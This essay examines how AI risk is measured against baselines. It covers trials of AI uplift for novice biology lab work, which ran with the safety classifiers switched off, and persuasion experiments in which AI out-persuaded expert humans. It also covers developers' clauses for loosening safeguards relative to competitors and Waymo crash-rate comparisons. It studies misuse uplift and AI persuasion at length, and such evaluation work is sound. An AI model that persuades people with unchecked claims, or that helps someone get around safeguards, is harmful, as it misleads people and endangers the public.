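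They reached different conclusions about two threats. They judged that open models added little to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and more recent estimates of AI's effect on cybercrime rest largely on modelling. For sexual images made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk, even though the harm was already large. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them, all of women. But the new models could be adapted to depict a particular person and took little skill to use, and some could run on a phone. A long history of harm without AI therefore doesn't show that AI adds little to it.

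The fifth step makes the answer depend on people other than the attacker. The same model may add little risk if software companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software, and a lot if they don't. This is an interaction, like the one in the claims office. A trial with volunteers cannot measure it because the trial holds the defences constant or omits them.

Early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), but a trial with so few teams could have detected only a very large difference, and the models dated from summer 2023. *Evaluating Human-AI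 Safety* criticises later tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for inadequate samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a senior researcher on the trial described next, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner with access to such a model could do anything new in a real laboratory.

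Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

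The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. They had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so those filters did not block help the models could give. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, and three more would have made the AI group's rate more than a third higher than the internet group's.

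The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access may therefore have cut completion by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, an increase of about 22 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The trial therefore rules out the large absolute increase it was designed to find, but not the possibility that AI doubled a low rate.

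Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial using the same kind of one-sided test would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. How much such a rise matters depends on how many people attempt the actual crime and how much damage one success would do. A few extra successes per hundred attempts would be a modest problem for most crimes but a disaster if the crime were starting a pandemic.

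AI looked more helpful on the individual tasks, with higher success rates in four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025), but that analysis excludes people after randomisation, which weakens the protection against bias. The AI group also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones.

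Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the five tasks together. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it is for a different quantity. The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, but the model still gives a ratio of 1.32 for it because the model also uses results from the separate tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. AI most plausibly gave a modest benefit, but it may have given none.

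Neither group's completion rate measures the share of beginners who could make a dangerous virus, because the laboratory was already equipped, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and nobody had to obtain materials or join the steps into one process. These simplifications affected both groups, so they distort the comparison between them less than they distort the rates. They could still distort the comparison if AI helps more, or less, with the parts that the trial left out.

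### What the internet-only group had

Keeping a control group away from AI is difficult. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so people told only to avoid chatbots may still read AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked both the summaries and the chatbots. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

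In a trial that let the control group see AI summaries, the summaries would shrink the measured effect, just as the effect measured in Dane County may have shrunk because the judge learned from the scores. If a fraction *c* of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured difference is (1 − *c*) times the true one. For example, if half the control group benefits, a true rise from 10% to 20% would be measured as 5 percentage points instead of 10.

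Blocking the AI summaries solves that problem, but it also recreates an internet that ordinary users are losing. A trial that blocks them measures what AI adds to that older internet. A government needs a control group that sees the summaries if it wants to know what a new chatbot adds for people who already see them. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a report that describes its control group as "internet-only" should state whether the summaries were blocked.

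The internet group also could not ask other people for help, which real wrongdoers may be able to do. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The trial was meant to represent a beginner working alone. If a patient beginner could get similar advice from strangers online, part of any benefit found in the AI group would come from being able to ask questions, and the trial would overstate what AI adds for that person.

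### Later trials and newer models

Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through the trial, when the models came out in August. Those models are now more than a year old, and how much newer ones would help depends on why the AI group did so poorly. Newer models might help a good deal if the earlier ones mainly gave bad advice, but improving the written advice would help little if beginners mainly lacked manual skill.

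In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the participants' chats and notebooks. They focused on the choice of materials, which required computer analysis but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to complete that task, which suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that a large number then used them. Only 29 people made choices in their final attempt that could have worked.

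Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, while 12 out of 56 is 21%. Manual skill may therefore have been less of a barrier than it seemed, although the 29 may have been more capable participants who might have done better at the bench anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. A larger uplift is therefore plausible, but measuring it would require a new trial.

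Trials using computer-based tasks have found larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models often scored even higher without the beginners, so the beginners were failing to draw out the models' best answers or were overriding good ones.

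The results of the laboratory trial and the computer trial are compatible, because a written test measures only whether people reach a correct answer, and in a laboratory they must then carry out the work. Uplift depends on the combination of model, user, task and baseline, so a figure from one combination is weak evidence about another.

Before a model's release, Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, tested how much it helped people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Volunteers with limited scientific training planned with either a conventional search engine or the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each volunteer had used. In a further comparison, volunteers wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers confirmed a material uplift in only one of the four fields,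 radiological weapons. In other fields, experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as expert-level, so a model can give such instructions without making plans measurably better than a search engine does.

The comparison of first and second drafts is the weaker part of this design. On the second day, volunteers had both the model and extra time, and most people can improve a plan by returning to it. No group revised without the model, so the measured improvement could come from the model, the extra time, or both. The comparison between separate groups on the first day avoids this problem. Both comparisons use grades for written plans, which nobody had to carry out.

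Developers' public statements suggest more concern than the laboratory result does. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. This is consistent with a trial that found no significant uplift. The companies want evidence that a model is safe, whereas a significance test requires evidence that it is dangerous, so "cannot rule out" and "did not find" may both describe the same wide interval. For the laboratory trial, that interval ran from a large reduction to more than a doubling.

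Before the results were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, overestimating both rates. Translating uplift into harm takes a further estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The increase in risk is smaller than the uplift because many such outbreaks would not involve a beginner with a chatbot. For example, if a quarter of the risk came from beginners and that part rose fivefold, the total would be 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2 times its old level. The quarter is an assumption, and no trial has measured the actual fraction.

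### Human experts as the baseline

A search engine is a natural baseline for someone who needs information, but for someone who needs to change people's minds, the alternative to AI is usually another person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with almost 19,000 written conversations. The topics were ordinary political issues and a charity appeal, but a swindler or propagandist would rely on the same skill.

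In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy with an AI model or a human, and rated their agreement again. The table gives, in percentage points, the effect of each kind of human persuader compared with a neutral chat on another topic, and the AI's advantage over that group.

| Baseline | Effect of the baseline | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
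| Neutral chat | 0 | about 13 |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect is similar in every row, but its marginal effect falls by two thirds between the first row and the last. Which row applies depends on what the wrongdoer would have done without AI. The first row fits a lone swindler who would not have written to anyone, while a government that already employs skilled propagandists belongs near the bottom and gains much less from each conversation.

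Hackenburg and colleagues also investigated where the AI's advantage came from. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A platform that limited the length or speed of messages might therefore remove most of the AI's advantage.

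The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' effect is uncertain (1.5 to 11.6 pence), so the ratio is also uncertain, but the 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is well established.

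Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left an AI advantage of 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would not matter to a fraudster who needs only one payment right away, but a campaign to change an electorate's opinions would have to repeat the conversations.

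Comparing one conversation with another leaves out the increase in the number of conversations, which may be AI's main contribution to this kind of wrongdoing. In an invented example, a swindler can hold 20 conversations a day in person, each with a 1% chance of success, and AI lets him hold 1,000, each with a 2% chance. AI doubles his success rate and multiplies his exposure, the number of conversations, by 50. His daily successes therefore rise a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 20. Hackenburg and colleagues recognise that AI could remove the limit that a shortage of human workers places on scams. They also point out that account checks may keep AI from reaching its targets, and that their volunteers were paid to stay for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

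### Before AI, after AI, or a competitor

Researchers who agree to compare AI with existing tools still have to decide whether those tools include other AI. A *pre-AI baseline* is the world without AI models, which researchers approximate with an internet-only group. A *post-AI baseline* includes the models that people can already use. With a *competitor baseline*, which is narrower still, researchers compare a company's model with a particular rival's.

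In another invented example, 20 in every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with search engines alone, 50 succeed with the AI models already on the market, and 52 succeed once a new model is also available. The new model's marginal risk against the post-AI baseline is 2 per 1,000, which is the figure a company needs when deciding whether to release it. AI as a whole, including the new model, has added 32 per 1,000 to the pre-AI baseline, and a government needs this figure when deciding whether to regulate AI.

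The post-AI baseline can leave a large harm attributed to nobody. If two companies sell equally capable models and either one is enough to raise successes from 20 to 50, withdrawing one model prevents nothing, because attackers will use the other. Each company can correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing both models would prevent 30 successes. Here the separate effects of withdrawing each model add up to less than the total increase in harm, whereas in the claims office the separate effects of reversing each change added up to more.

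Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compare this with the case of a worker who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because they drop the usual requirement that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. An AI company that accurately estimates its marginal contribution to a harm as zero could therefore still be liable in some places.

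A moving baseline also hides the gradual erosion of safety that French tram rules are meant to prevent. If each new model is 5% riskier than the last, ten such steps raise risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A rule that allowed each model to be 5% riskier than its predecessor would pass all ten, whereas a cap of 25% above the original level would stop the fifth, which is about 28% above it.

No realistic trial could detect the increase in risk from one model to the next. A 5% relative increase in the internet group's completion rate, for example, would raise it from 6.6% to 6.9%. A one-sided test would need about 72,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A company that tests every model against the last one will therefore almost always find no significant increase, whether or not risk is rising. Comparing models with a fixed baseline is more likely to detect a rise,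 because the increases add up over time.

### The developers' case for comparing with competitors

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, documents that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what protections those require. Williams and colleagues found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors, explicitly or by implication. Such references were becoming more common. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic added a broader clause in 2024, and OpenAI added its own in April 2025.

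The clauses differed in strength. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the risk would be small, and would also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's position, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Meta placed a model in its highest risk category only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model, so two equally dangerous models could both fall outside the category.

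Companies often revise these policies, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026, so the 2025 wording is evidence of the reasoning but may no longer be in force.

The reasoning has some force, because strict safeguards on one model may inconvenience honest users and protect nobody if a terrorist can download an unprotected model of the same ability. Safeguards also cost money and delay releases, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind competitors, although no framework says so. The argument is strongest when attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both.

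Williams and colleagues doubt that those conditions usually hold. An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use the most famous one instead. An open model may require computing equipment and skill that a commercial chatbot does not. An attacker may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

The argument fails more plainly for accidents. A model that sometimes encourages suicide does more harm as more people use it, and those additional users are no safer because a competitor's model is equally bad. The risk that developers lose control of a system also adds up across models. If each model carries an independent 1% risk, the combined risk is about 2% for two models and almost 10% for ten.

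Companies also have trouble establishing the facts. Anthropic could test its own model, Claude Opus 4, freely, but when it applied stronger protections to the model in 2025, it had not yet determined whether they were required. It would know less about the abilities of a rival's model, and less still about protections that the rival keeps secret. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's.

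If several companies adopt such clauses, the least careful developer sets the standard for the others. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than its competitor, which limits how far it could lower its protections, but that limit drops whenever a less protective competitor appears. French tram regulators prevent this by refusing to accept a system with a poor safety record as a reference. An equivalent rule for AI would let companies compare themselves only with competitors that had adequate protections, whereas the 2025 clauses applied when a competitor lacked them.

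Amazon's policy allowed for more than one baseline. It measured uplift against "other publicly available research or existing tools", which could include rival models, but the control group in Amazon's later study (Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had a conventional search engine. That is closer to a pre-AI baseline, and it makes uplift easier to find than a comparison with another company's chatbot would.

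A pre-AI baseline is needed to reveal accumulation, but it becomes harder to measure every year. Recruits have now used chatbots at school and at work, and they bring what they learned into an internet-only group. Researchers could repeat the same tasks with newer models and use the results from the 2025 internet-only group as a fixed reference. But they would be comparing people recruited in different years, without random assignment to make the groups alike, so a change in the students could be mistaken for a change in the AI.

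## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless taxis provide *outcome data*, or records of the harm that occurred, which the misuse trials lacked. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes the number of miles its cars drive. Researchers can divide its crashes by those miles to get a crash rate, and can calculate a similar rate for human drivers in the same cities from police records and government mileage estimates.

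Institutions in other fields often count AI incidents without knowing how many cases there were in total. Even on the roads, the law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can work out how often the other companies' cars crash.

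Nobody assigns trips at random to Waymo or to a human driver, so researchers have to argue that the miles driven by humans are similar enough to Waymo's to compare. Most of the differences between studies come from how researchers try to make the two sets of miles similar.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 preprint by three IIHS researchers, analysed the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, because companies often filed several reports on one crash and General Motors filed duplicates of everything its subsidiary Cruise reported. The researchers excluded 239 incidents because they happened off public roads, because a person was driving, or because they were not really crashes (a parking-gate arm had come down on a car, for example). They excluded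 two more because the descriptions were too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes with the automation engaged.

Most of the 736 crashes were very minor. Until June 2025, companies had to report any property damage, whereas human drivers in California and Texas generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than $1,000 of damage. Many people don't report even those. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors and the publicity that a well-known company attracts. They classed 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

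Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes over 49.957 million miles without a driver in the period, or 1.28 per million miles. In the same urban areas, human drivers were in 901,525 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

That interval accounts only for chance. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count matters more. The table compares Waymo's driverless incident rate under each of three definitions with the human rate of 4.06.

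| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The unfiltered federal reports include scratches that police records leave out, so comparing the two would unfairly make Waymo's cars appear to crash far more often than people do. For the two rates to be equal, about 203 of the 372 incidents would have to be reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers counted as reportable.

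Some of the federal reports mention police involvement, which provides a rough check. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues classed as reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. The last group is so large that these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted, though they infer that their count may be too high. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless incidents, police were involved in about 83 of them, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so the difference may be larger than 59%.

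None of Waymo's crashes in the study was fatal, but this is weak evidence that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet with the same fatal crash rate would have none about a third of the time.

### Why San Francisco looks different

The difference between Waymo and human drivers varied widely by city.

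| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is too uncertain to interpret because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. The San Francisco figure is based on 16 million miles, so its difference from the Phoenix figure needs an explanation. Waymo's crash rate was somewhat higher in San Francisco, but most of the difference arises because the human crash rate there was only about half the rate in Phoenix.

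One likely reason is that Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco County, while the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) uses a police-reported rate of 5.86 per million miles for human drivers in the county alone. Waymo's 1.56 would be 73% below that, which is close to the results for Phoenix and Los Angeles. The county rate is for passenger vehicles in 2022, so it is not an exact substitute.

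Police recording may be another reason. Injury crashes make up about 53% of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area, but only 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's damage threshold for reporting was lower, at $300, and police around San Francisco may also record fewer minor crashes. Either would make San Francisco's human drivers look safer relative to Phoenix's than they are. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate is about 75% to 81% lower than human drivers' in all three cities, although San Francisco's result is based on only five Waymo crashes.

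The overall figure of 68% could also mislead if Waymo drove mainly in cities or years with unusual human crash rates. Phoenix supplied 56% of Waymo's miles but 43% of the human miles. Applying the human crash rate for the same city and year to each Waymo mile gives about 206 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 69% fewer, so the mix of cities and years makes almost no difference to the overall figure.

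### Waymo's figures and the choice of benchmark

Waymo's researchers account for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human crash count, whereas IIHS removes minor crashes from Waymo's. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the recorded human rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by 47%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, crashes with airbag deployments and crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

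By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. There were about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the human benchmark. The injury benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes, but the serious-injury benchmark does not. Without that correction, the injury benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

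These percentages depend on whether the human miles resemble Waymo's in several respects:

- **Roads.** Both IIHS and Waymo leave out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the IIHS study. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened there.
- **Vehicles.** Waymo's benchmark includes only passenger vehicles. IIHS used all vehicles, because its mileage data did not separate them, but passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.
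- **Places.** IIHS used whole urban areas. Waymo uses counties and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and to have more crashes.
- **Units.** In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's own rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison, and using the first would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

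Neither organisation could adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't record it. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Driving late at night is riskier, so if Waymo does more of it, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If its cars do more of their driving on such roads, slower traffic may account for part of the reduction in injuries.

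San Francisco shows how much these choices matter. The table lists four versions of the human injury-crash rate there.

| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Police reports, whole urban area (IIHS) | 1.27 |
| Police reports, county only | 3.98 |
| County, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 |
| Waymo's latest, corrected and weighted by neighbourhood | 6.71 |

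The years differ too, so the choices named in the table don't explain all of the fivefold range. Waymo's latest rate in the city is 0.67, 90% below the highest benchmark. San Francisco therefore has the largest reduction of any city in Waymo's figures, but the smallest of the three large samples in the IIHS study. But 0.67 is also 47% below the lowest benchmark, even though Waymo's count includes injuries that police may never have recorded. So Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is much more certain than its exact size.

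The evidence on minor crashes is less clear. Kusano and colleagues used two human benchmarks for San Francisco crashes with any damage or injury: 10.49 per million miles, based on corrected police records, and 64.9, from ride-hail cars fitted with recording equipment. Three of their six comparisons at this level significantly favoured Waymo, and three were not significant. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. That dataset includes only about a million Waymo miles, so the small difference could easily be due to chance.

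Waymo's early injury results were also unstable because they were based on few crashes. In December 2023, Waymo (2023) announced an 85% reduction in injury crashes over 7.14 million miles. The first version of the paper, which Kusano posted that month, gave 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.78 for human drivers. The final version, from October 2024, gave 0.6 and 2.80, an 80% reduction. Over 7.14 million miles, the two Waymo rates correspond to about three and four crashes, so one more injury crash would explain the revision.

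### Separating the driver from the car

Some of Waymo's advantage may come from its vehicles, since the average human driver has an older car with fewer safety features. The insurer Swiss Re studied this with Waymo by comparing liability claims, which other people make for damage or injury. The study compared claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with two human baselines, one for all vehicles and one for recent models with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results.

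| Type of claim | Waymo compared with all vehicles | Waymo compared with recent vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

By these figures, recent human-driven vehicles also have fewer claims than the average human-driven vehicle. For every 100 property-damage claims that human-driven vehicles have on average over some distance, Waymo has 12. That is 14% of the number for recent human-driven vehicles, which is therefore about 12 / 0.14 = 86. Replacing the average human-driven vehicle with a recent one thus removes about 14 claims, and replacing its human driver with Waymo removes another 74. For bodily injury, the same calculation gives a fall of about 20 claims, from 100 to 80, and then a fall to 8. The falls of 14 and 20 are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

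Swiss Re's study covers human drivers in older and newer cars, and Waymo's software in new cars. Nobody has tested Waymo's software in an ordinary older car, which would lack the sensors it needs. The study therefore cannot show whether automation and a newer car reinforce each other's effects.

The recent-vehicle baseline doesn't fully isolate the effect of the car either, because people who buy new cars may differ from other drivers in age, income or caution. Some of the 14 claims may be due to the drivers rather than the car. Even if all 14 were due to the car, most of the gap would remain.

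### Credit for the whole service

The remaining difference is attributable to Waymo's service as a whole, not to its driving software alone. Launching a robotaxi service is a *bundled change*, because the software comes with a company that maintains the cars, limits where they go and employs people to help them. In the 2023 study, the cars stayed off roads with speed limits above 50 miles per hour and did not operate in heavy rain or thick fog. A car in an unusual situation can contact a remote worker for information, which Waymo considers part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. None of these studies compares Waymo cars with and without remote help, so the workers' contribution is unknown.

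Waymo's totals also combine data from many versions of its software and hardware. Recent versions count for more because the fleet has grown, but a dangerous update could be hard to detect among hundreds of millions of earlier miles. Waymo tests each new version separately before releasing it.

For a regulator applying the French GAME principle, the whole service is the right thing to compare with human drivers. That comparison is less useful to a city whose robotaxi operator wants to halve its remote staff, or to a company that wants to use the software with its own maintenance and routes. Both would change the procedure around the AI, so the crash rates measured so far might not apply.

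Empty cars also contribute to the low injury rate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved cars with nobody inside. Of these, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated the size of this effect for driverless cars generally. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 65.6% of those with human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28.1% of those with driverless cars. The driverless figure rose to 43.8% when Jang counted only occupied cars. This reduced the gap from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. Occupied cars may drive at different times and on different routes from empty ones, which would affect the estimate.

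Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common. This is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the reduction. An empty car also improves public safety if it replaces a car with a driver inside, though an empty trip that nobody would otherwise have driven adds traffic and some risk.

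According to Waymo's latest figures, its cars have about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. Ignoring any effect on other traffic, the service therefore reduces injury crashes if more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. Waymo says on its website that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, but the 80% should apply to the share of Waymo's own miles that would not otherwise have been driven. If that share were 90%, crashes would rise even if total driving in the city barely changed.

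The human baseline is also a mixture, since it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for measuring the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo, but it doesn't show whether the software drives as well as a sober, attentive person. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard. Nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for such driving. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the human average does not by itself make a service safe.

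### Comparing crash types without mileage

Because other companies keep their mileage private, Jang examined whether crashes involving driverless cars have a different mix of types from those involving human-driven ones, a comparison that doesn't require mileage. The federal files contained 2,450 usable incidents from 2021 to 2026. Of these, 828 fell between 2021 and 2024, the years for which NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes was available for comparison. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the written descriptions into NHTSA's crash types.

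Jang repeated the comparison with several definitions of a reportable crash and of driverless operation, and two differences held throughout. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between 16% and 56% of the human share.

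Other differences disappeared on closer analysis. When Jang counted every crash that ended with a tow, the share of backing crashes was 10.3 times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. But companies often tow a driverless car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no backing crashes remained.

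A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes does not mean a lower rate of them. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 10 of them single-vehicle. A driverless fleet with 200 crashes over the same distance, 10 of them single-vehicle, would have half the human share but the same rate. Jang accepts that the method cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. The results fit the mileage-based studies, however, since IIHS found that Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower than the human rate, a larger difference than for crashes overall.

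Rear-end collisions allow another comparison without mileage, because the number of times cars are hit from behind can stand in for how much they are on the road. Among human drivers, each two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking driver and one struck, a ratio of 1. Jang found a ratio of 0.12 for driverless cars (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck one. The IIHS data give a similar ratio, with 2 Waymo cars striking and 13 struck. If driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, the ratio exaggerates their advantage. IIHS's rates are some evidence against this, because other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers, although that estimate is also compatible with no difference.

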